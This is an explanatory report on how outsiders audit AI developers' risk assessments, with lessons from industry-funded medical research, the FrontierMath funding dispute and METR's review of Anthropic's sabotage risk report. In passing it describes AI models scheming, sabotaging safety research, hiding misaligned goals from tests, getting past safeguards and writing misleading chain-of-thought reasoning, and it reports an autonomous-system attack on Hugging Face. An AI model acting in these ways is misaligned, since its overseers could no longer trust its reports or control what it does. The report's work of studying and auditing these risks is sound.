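# Independent auditing of risk assessments that AI developers write or commission

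## What AI developers' risk assessments are and who checks them

Companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish assessments of how dangerous those models are. These assessments cover severe dangers: a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, a model that works covertly against its developer's intentions, or AI that speeds up AI research until people can no longer supervise the research. The developer's own staff write most of these documents, often with material from outsiders the developer has engaged. Independent auditing means that someone outside the company checks the assessment against the evidence behind it and reports the result. The practice is only a few years old and its rules are unsettled. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*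 that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit entails.

### The documents and what rests on them

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary. By February 2025, a list in *Updates* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also included policies from Amazon, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

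A framework is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer has said that stronger safeguards or further analysis are needed. One example is the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. Developers typically work in two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers. Staff first test whether a model crosses a threshold. If it does, they add safeguards, test whether these work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

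A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, giving its test results and safety findings. In a risk report, which may cover several models, the writers go further and argue from evidence to a conclusion about how large the risks are. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (a model's having aims that its developer did not intend) uses eight numbered claims to reach an overall assessment of risk. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment of a pervasive and so far unknown kind is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, drawn from sources such as experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, and none is stronger than "unlikely". The stronger conclusion therefore depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are. Auditors of risk reports spend much of their time on inferences like this one.

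According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), test results help determine whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should focus on. The paper acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

### Who writes the assessment and who pays for it

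In the simplest case, the developer writes the assessment itself. Four Anthropic employees wrote the company's first risk report of this type, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which was presented as practice for obligations that the company's own policy might later impose.

A developer can also engage an outside evaluator to test a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside teams early versions of a model before release. Where the test calls for it, they also receive versions without the usual safeguards, or access to the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. The outside tests of GPT-5 included long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. OpenAI offers every outside assessor compensation, as fees or as credit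 for using its models. Some decline it, and OpenAI states that no payment depends on the result. OpenAI then publishes a summary of much of what they find in its own system card. In a survey response to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI gave its o3 model as an example and named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as testers it had worked with.

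Lastly, a developer can fund a study or a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and later cite the results as evidence. The developer's influence is hardest to see in this case, because a score on an outside benchmark looks like an independent measurement. Readers cannot tell from the score who paid for the questions or whether the developer saw them in advance. OpenAI's evidence on GPT-5 included two measures from outside organisations, METR's time-horizon test and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test.

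An assessor can also depend on a developer for things other than money. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Of the 15 model evaluation reports it lists from March 2023 to September 2026, METR marks 12 as partnerships with a developer. The other three had no company involvement and cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download. Every report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model had the company's cooperation. This report therefore uses "commissioned assessment" for any assessment that the developer pays for, requests or makes possible.

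### Parties, audits and evaluations

Other industries have long classified quality checks by who does them. The maker of a product carries out a first-party check, a customer carries out a second-party check, and a body that is neither carries out a third-party check. Two Anthropic researchers who had not written the pilot risk report carried out a first-party check when they reviewed it. A bank that tests a model before buying it carries out a second-party check. METR's review of the same pilot report was a third-party check. These categories don't depend on who pays, so a third-party auditor may still rely on the developer's fees for income. The AI industry uses the terms more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum allows a developer's own employees to do some of the work it lists under third-party assessment, provided that they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they are assessing.

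An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do and yields a new result, such as the share of hacking tasks that the model completes. An audit checks, against some standard, whether the evidence supports a claim that somebody has already made. The two overlap, since running a test again is one way to check a claim about it. But a developer can commission many good evaluations without anyone auditing the document that draws conclusions from them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes connecting the two activities by designing outside assessments around "verifying or falsifying" the developer's stated safety claims.

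The Frontier Model Forum makes a related distinction between confirmatory and robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, an outside assessor examines the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests, check whether they measure the right thing, or trace the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. For example, a quiz about pathogens may measure knowledge of general microbiology but not the ability to build a weapon. In a robustness assessment, the outside assessor uses different methods, either running tests of its own design or deliberately attacking the model's safeguards.

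OpenAI has used both confirmatory and robustness work. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff trained the model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They wanted to know whether a malicious user could push it past a threshold in OpenAI's framework. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so the confirmatory work consisted of outsiders reviewing OpenAI's methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the experiment in response and explained why it did not adopt the other recommendations. For robustness work, outside teams each tested GPT-5 with their own methods.

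Confirmatory review and robustness testing both leave gaps. Confirmatory reviewers work within the developer's framework, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests. Robustness testers give a second opinion on the model but may never read the developer's report. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from any critical threshold, but the estimate of that distance usually comes from the developer's own assessment, which is what the reviewer is supposed to check.

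The Forum also lists a service it calls supplementation, in which outside experts provide the developer with skills or extra labor. The Forum says this has less to do with testing safety claims, and it is not an audit.

### The main organisations

Seven bodies recur in this field.

- METR measures what models can do without human help and reviews developers' risk reports. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023.
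- Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, meaning that a model covertly subverts its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that studies model behaviour and builds tools for examining it.
- Goodfire is a company that analyses the internal workings of models.
- SecureBio specialises in biological risks and made the Virology Capabilities Test.
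- Accenture, the consulting firm, tests models and safeguards for Anthropic through Faculty, its specialist AI business.
- The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests models, sometimes jointly with its American counterpart.

Outside assessors do not all serve the same purpose. OpenAI has said that Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement looks much like contract work. In the Forum's terms, it is closer to supplementation than to a check.

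### From tests before release to evaluators inside the company

This type of outside testing goes back to March 2023, when METR, then under another name, reported on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Governments joined the following year, when US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October release. They tested its biological, hacking and software-development abilities and the strength of its safeguards. In these exercises, the outsiders examined a model, usually a nearly finished one, and the developer decided what the results meant for its overall view of the risk.

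In October 2025, Anthropic published its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2025) reviewed the whole argument and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but found that some of the reasoning might be overconfident. METR then wrote its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and non-public information. The report assessed each company as a whole, including how it used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of following product launches.

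That wider scope gained a practical justification in the summer of 2026, when autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. The argument about timing is strong, but Apollo was preparing to do the embedded work it recommends.

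On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" the same month, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic announced an agreement with Accenture on September 18, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and one with METR on October 15. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of these "embedded" arrangements differ considerably, and Transluce warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

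### An interested party with private evidence

The people who know most about a model's dangers work for the company that built it. They have watched the training, read the failed tests and handled the incidents. But the company benefits if they assess the model as below a risk threshold, because crossing the threshold would bring extra safeguards and analysis. This incentive can affect an assessment even if nobody lies, because someone has to decide which tests to run, how much effort to put into elicitation (bringing out a model's full ability), which results to publish and how to word them, and in each case some choices are more convenient for the company than others.

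In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Much of the data behind AI developers' risk assessments is secret, so a sceptical reader can't check it as they could in most sciences. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are genuine, but they also let a company withhold evidence that would embarrass it. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, it was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent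 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. A reader of such an audit has to trust the auditor instead of the developer, and the auditor can see the evidence only with the developer's permission.

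## How paying for research changes what it finds

According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of studies since the mid-1990s on how industry money affects medical research. They have repeatedly found that trials paid for by a product's maker favour the maker more often than other trials do. This can happen without anyone inventing data, through ordinary decisions like those AI developers make when they assess their own models. The direction of the bias depends on the developer's purpose. A developer wants high scores when advertising a model, but low scores on tests of dangerous abilities when arguing that the model is safe to release.

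### The decisions that tilt a result

Funding can influence research from the start, through the choice of what to study. Among research projects that the food industry sponsored, 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% looked at highly processed food, according to a study summarised in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Every one of those projects may have been sound. In AI, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classifies 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five large developers and six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on work done before release, and only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise once people use a product, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical advice. The universities' share was only 6%, so company interests can't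 explain much of the neglect. Academics also lack the usage data that such work needs.

The choice of comparison also affects what a study finds. A drug looks better beside a placebo than beside the best existing treatment. *The novelty exposed* (2026) faults AI developers on a related point. It covers 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download, and only 8 reran the rival models under a single setup. Twenty-two copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, so a gap between two models may come from differences in how each was tested. Risk reports involve a similar choice when they estimate how much a model adds to a criminal's abilities. The estimate is smaller if the comparison group already has a good search engine and an older model.

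How hard the testers try also matters. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers claiming that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, had improved models' reasoning. They did not find the improvements, because the original papers' scores for the models before this training were well below those published elsewhere. In a test for dangerous abilities, the mistake that suits the developer is making too little effort to draw out its own model's abilities, since this produces a reassuring result.

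The testers then choose an analysis. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting, with a range of plausible instructions. Most published scores were above the median score from these tests. The paper notes that this need not be deliberate, because a team may report the score from the instruction that worked best during development.

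Researchers also have freedom in choosing statistical thresholds. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that Meta's researchers accepted a p-value below 0.1 as evidence that Facebook benefits well-being. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least that large if there were no real effect.) Joint studies of possible harm during the 2020 American election used stricter rules. One found that people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076 and the study treated the result as not significant. This correction is good practice, but the looser rule for benefits is a problem.

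Results also depend on who decides when to stop testing. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few developers test many private variants and withdraw scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the best score would have been, on average, about two standard errors too high. The real variants surely differed in quality, so part of any gain was genuine. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities could bias the result downward by repeating a test until a score fell below a capability threshold.

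Visitors to the leaderboard never saw the withdrawn scores, so withdrawing a score was also a decision about what to publish. How common such selection is across AI remains uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models look more capable on benchmarks that leading developers report than on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant difference. The test could detect a broad tendency to favour certain benchmarks, but it was less suited to catching a developer that ran one benchmark many times and published the best run.

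The last step in a study is summarizing the results. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, its marketing included a chart comparing o3's score of 25.2% on a difficult mathematics test with 2.0% for the previous best model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reproduces the chart. OpenAI had run the test itself and also owned the problems, but the public didn't learn about the ownership until a month later.

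### How large the effect is

The best-known measurement comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a systematic review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane. The review covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials. In the pooled results, sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often (a risk ratio of 1.27).

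| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The result on harms, which would be the closest parallel to AI risk, is nearly uninformative because its confidence interval is so wide. The last row suggests that sponsors benefit from how findings are worded as well as from the data. Medical researchers call this favorable wording spin.

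Tobacco research shows much larger differences. Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking published between 1980 and 1995. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with tobacco ties were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking was harmless, but this figure is an odds ratio, which can be far larger than the ratio between the two groups' percentages. A 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, cited in *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, showed that 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of studies funded by the tobacco industry.

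### Do sponsors simply back winners?

Sponsored studies might come out well because companies pay to test products they have good reason to think will succeed. In that case, the funding would not have changed the results. Cochrane's comparison can't rule this out, since the sponsored and unsponsored trials often tested different drugs.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) separates the two explanations by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, for example, funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. In the three trials with other funding, Effexor did better in only one. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own maker or marketer was involved in the trial (0.17 standard deviations on a base of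 0.35).

Oostrom found that companies test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker ones, but the 49% effect remained when both choices were held fixed. As far as the records showed, differences in dose, trial length or patients didn't explain it either. Most of the effect went away when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, so the main cause was that sponsors' disappointing trials were less likely to be published.

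A company can also bias the evidence by choosing whom to fund, which is harder to rule out. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and their co-authors describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose methods already tend to produce results it likes and doesn't interfere with their work. These researchers are honest and would have reached the same conclusions without the money. But the money lets them do more studies and advance further in their careers, which shifts the published record toward the company's preferred results. The passive-smoking reviews could reflect this process, since the reviewers were all judging the same broad subject and a tobacco company could choose those who already doubted the harm. An AI developer could similarly hire evaluators known for cautious claims about what models can do.

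### Why good marks on a checklist are not enough

Sponsored trials can be biased without being badly run. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to groups, followed them up or reported their chosen outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, meaning that patients and staff were less likely to know who was receiving which treatment. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, found 13 studies that had compared methods, none of which rated industry-funded research as poorer.

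Drug companies have the money and regulatory experience to run trials carefully. Standard checklists mostly examine how carefully a trial was run, rather than how its question and comparison were chosen. A perfectly blinded trial scores well even if it compares a drug with a weak rival. A trial can also score well when it is the only one published out of several, because the checklist is applied to one trial at a time.

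Chemical regulators have had the same difficulty with Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules meant to make laboratory tests consistent and reliable. According to *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, the US Food and Drug Administration continued to declare bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, safe at current exposures, relying mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed these rules. A panel of 38 experts had reviewed about 700 articles and reached a very different view of the risks.

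The bisphenol A dispute also involved a risk assessment that the American Plastics Council commissioned from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The center judged the evidence of harm at low doses to be very weak. In *Bisphenol A*, vom Saal and Hughes (2006) objected that the center had reviewed only 19 of the many available studies, and that a full review led to the opposite conclusion. They had a stake too, because they were defending their own work, but readers can check whether studies were left out without trusting either side.

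An auditor who checks an AI risk report against a list of good practices could be misled. The developer may have documented every test it reported, hidden from graders which model they were grading, and shared its code. None of that shows whether it picked the right test, tried hard enough, or left out other tests that went badly. The auditor also needs a list of everything the developer ran or considered, and needs to judge the developer's choice of baseline separately from how well it ran the tests.

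Researchers disagree about whether funding itself belongs on the checklist. Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, argued in Medical Xpress (2017) that assessment tools should consider it, because no validated method existed for detecting such subtle biases. Conrad and Becker (2011) had taken the opposite view in *Chemical Safety Studies*. Becker worked for the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. They accepted that researchers had documented funding bias in drug trials, but said that somebody always pays for science, and that governments and environmental groups can also influence results. This is a fair reason to look at every funder, including charities that give money because they believe AI is dangerous. But it doesn't show that every funder has the same effect, and the drug trials suggest that a direct financial stake in the product matters a great deal.

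### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The clearest AI case is FrontierMath, a mathematics test that the nonprofit research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI's o3 model scored 25.2% on it. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the test, and Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that models could not be trained on them. On December 20, the day OpenAI unveiled o3, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" in a new version of its paper. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to that sentence and reported that many people who had worked on the benchmark had not known of the connection.

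Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement and got it only ahead of the o3 launch.

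Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised on LessWrong and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with its contributors. The contract only partly explained the silence, because Epoch later acknowledged that it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying but had not done so consistently. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

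Nat McAleese replied for OpenAI on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. Critics were unpersuaded, and the AI sceptic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen.

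None of this showed that the 25.2% was wrong. But the verbal agreement was a weak safeguard, even if OpenAI kept it. Several people in the discussion pointed out that a company can test each new version of a model on a set of problems and keep the changes that raise the score, without training on the problems. McAleese's denial covered that use too, but in January 2025 outsiders could not check it. One commenter found the denial plausible because OpenAI had received the problems only shortly before it announced o3.

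Epoch AI has kept working with OpenAI. Epoch's *Funders* page lists two OpenAI projects for 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data, as well as work for Google DeepMind. On the same page, Epoch commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access. The page gives dollar amounts for most donors but none for the companies, so readers can't tell how much of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI.

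### Industry ties in AI research

FrontierMath is one case, and researchers have only begun to count industry ties systematically. The most detailed count concerns social media research, where some of the companies that develop AI also control the data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken their money or collaborated with their staff. It found such ties in 49% of the papers, but readers could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Academic editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers disclosed this.

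The study defines ties broadly, so one paper co-authored with a Google employee counts, even if the researcher's later work has nothing to do with Google. It also measured which topics papers covered, not whether their results favored the companies. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms behave. That pattern would suit the companies, although the study couldn't show that funding had caused it.

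The evidence on AI research itself is more limited. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that 27.65% of papers on language processing had at least one author from industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more often and cite one another more heavily. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent paper on AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of 5 of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta.

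These studies show that the ties are common and often hidden. They do not compare the findings of funded and unfunded teams, so they give no AI equivalent of Cochrane's 1.27. Measuring one would require a design like Oostrom's, in which teams with different funders test the same model for the same ability. Researchers could do this now with models that anyone can download, but they would need developers' cooperation to do it with the most capable models.

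### What disclosure can fix

Disclosing who paid for a study lets readers discount its results if they know roughly by how much, but nobody knows this for AI. For psychiatric drugs, Oostrom estimated that properly discounting sponsored results would be associated with 10% fewer approvals and 8 to 18% fewer prescriptions.

The content of a disclosure matters as well. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guide to reporting medical trials, asks authors to describe the funder's exact role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. One of its model examples states that the drug company Merck took part in all of these and in writing the report. Epoch's acknowledgement in December 2024 disclosed OpenAI's support but not that OpenAI had the answers, which was what readers most needed to know. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guide for trial plans, notes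 that funders may provide free drugs, equipment or statistical services instead of cash. Free use of a developer's models, which METR accepts, is the same kind of support.

Control over publication may affect findings separately from funding. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* describes 82 industry-sponsored trials of antibody drugs. The results favoured the drug in 81% of trials where the funder held the data and publication rights, compared with 63.3% where it did not. The sample is small and the trials may have differed in other ways. Still, a funding disclosure that omits who could block publication leaves out a plausible source of bias.

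Full disclosure doesn't reveal unpublished results or make a weak comparison fair. Publicly registering a trial before running it does more to address missing results. Leading medical journals began requiring registration in 2005, and Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after that date and among registered trials, though other norms were changing at the same time. An AI developer could likewise register its tests, baselines and capability thresholds before it starts. It would have to do so early, because a company that controls its own laboratory can try out a study in private and register only the design that gave a favorable result.

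## How an auditor checks a risk report, step by step

Registration helps outsiders check tests that a developer has not yet run, but an auditor usually starts after the developer has finished testing and drafted a long report that ends in a judgment such as "very low risk". The auditor has to work back from that judgment to the evidence. Much of what outsiders know about how this is done comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. The earliest, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), describes in detail how METR did the work.

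### From the conclusion back to the evidence

An auditor first establishes which version of the report is under review. Developers revise their drafts during a review, and readers can easily mistake an opinion on one version for an opinion on another. Anthropic (2025) gives August 20 as the evidence cutoff for its pilot report and October 26 as the date of the final text. METR started its official review on August 20 and gave its verdict on the draft it received on October 26.

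The auditor also determines what the report covers. The pilot report was about sabotage, which Anthropic defined as misaligned autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". It did not cover biological weapons, so METR's agreement with it offers no reassurance about them. Anthropic extended the report's conclusion to other models that met certain conditions, and METR had to judge separately whether Opus 4.1 met them.

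Most sentences in a risk report could be wrong without affecting its conclusion, so the auditor next lists the claims that could change the conclusion if they were wrong. METR listed 16 for the pilot report. Three were conclusions, and three were general claims about Opus 4, such as that it was unreliable on very complex tasks. Nine dealt with routes by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model corrupting the safety research it was helping with. The remaining claim was that low risk on all nine routes meant low risk overall, which is true only if the nine include every important route. A developer can easily leave this assumption unstated, but Anthropic's August 2026 risk report made the adequacy of its list of threats a separate numbered claim.

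The auditor then arranges the claims as a tree, with the conclusion at the top and the evidence at the bottom, and works out how much the conclusion would change if a branch failed. Anthropic's August report provides much of this structure. Three of its claims concern the risk of severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment: models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment exists.

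Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such misalignment is 5% and that safeguards would contain it 60% of the time. The chance of uncontained misalignment is then 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. An auditor who thinks the evidence doesn't justify an estimate below 20% for the misalignment would get 8%. Doubt about the misalignment claim raises the final estimate this much because the claim about safeguards is too weak to offset it. Both claims could also be wrong for the same reason. A model with stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes might be better both at concealing misalignment from tests and at getting past safeguards, so multiplying the probabilities as though they were independent would understate the risk.

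METR had trouble weighing the lines of evidence in the pilot report. Anthropic cited test results, observations from informal early use and Opus 4's continuity with earlier models as evidence of the model's limits, but didn't rank them. METR asked Anthropic to state which findings would have changed its conclusion if they had been different.

### Documents and written questions

An auditor needs more than the public text to check the branches. For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the company's internal review, sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's alignment, and the internal evidence behind its decision that the model fell below a capability threshold for autonomy. It also let METR ask Apollo Research what it had observed when testing an early version of the model.

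METR had both the full and the public versions, so it could assess the redactions. It considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in the information, and whether any of the removed material was relevant to a disputed point. METR accepted the redactions but asked Anthropic to summarise what it was withholding about the difference in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. According to the final public text, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

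METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or reject, with a short explanation for each. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the abilities under test. Another was that METR had good enough access to get performance comparable to the best anyone at Anthropic had seen. A third was that Anthropic was withholding nothing that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. METR asked that Anthropic's employees be allowed to read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR could not publish the answers.

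After reading them, METR asked for details in five areas, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. The most useful exchange concerned the model's chain of thought. If training rewards or punishes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning whatever actually drives its behaviour, which makes the reasoning less informative to a reader. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the first answer, given quickly to a general question, was dishonest.

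Near the end, the auditor shares a draft of the review with the developer, which can then correct factual errors in it or fix problems in its own report. The auditor has to record what changed, because a softer final review might mean either that the report improved or that the auditor yielded to the developer. An earlier draft of METR's pilot review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Those totals understate how much changed, because some of the published issues were new. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication, and METR reports that this check did not change the review's conclusions or tone.

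### Three grades and three severities

METR grades the major claims separately on three points.

- *Adequacy of information* is about whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly, or has left gaps that it could easily fill.
- *Analytical rigour* is about whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is as confident as the evidence allows.
- *Agreement* is about whether METR believes the claim has strong support, counting evidence from outside the report as well.

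METR also rates each objection it raises as minor, significant, or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, or part of one, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion.

The most serious objection to a claim determines the claim's grades for information and rigour. A claim with no issues or only minor ones receives the grade "sufficient". In the pilot review, a claim with a significant issue received the grade "non-critical", which sounds milder than it is. METR's 2026 reviews of the Opus 4.6 report use the plainer label "significant issue(s)".

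The scheme is lenient because METR measures severity by how much an issue affects the key conclusion. If the auditor already believes for other reasons that the risk is low, even a large gap in the developer's argument counts only as "significant". METR raised no critical issues in its reviews of the pilot and Opus 4.6 reports, so a reader who looked only for critical issues would conclude that both reports were sound.

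Because agreement is graded separately, an auditor can accept a conclusion and still find it unsupported. The auditor may have better reasons for believing it than the developer gave. In summarising its work on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident in its verdict if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who reviews a model before release has no such evidence. METR (2026) made the same distinction elsewhere when it judged that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

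This distinction matters most for the next model. A developer will probably reuse an argument that an auditor appears to have approved. But the outside reasons that reassured the auditor, such as an uneventful release or a model too weak to do much harm, may no longer apply.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

Bowman and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that the risk of sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. Neither Anthropic nor METR was under pressure to reach a particular answer, because Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 was below the threshold at which its policy would require such a report.

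Anthropic based its case on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while carrying out complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across conversations. METR agreed with the first claim and "mostly" agreed with the other two.

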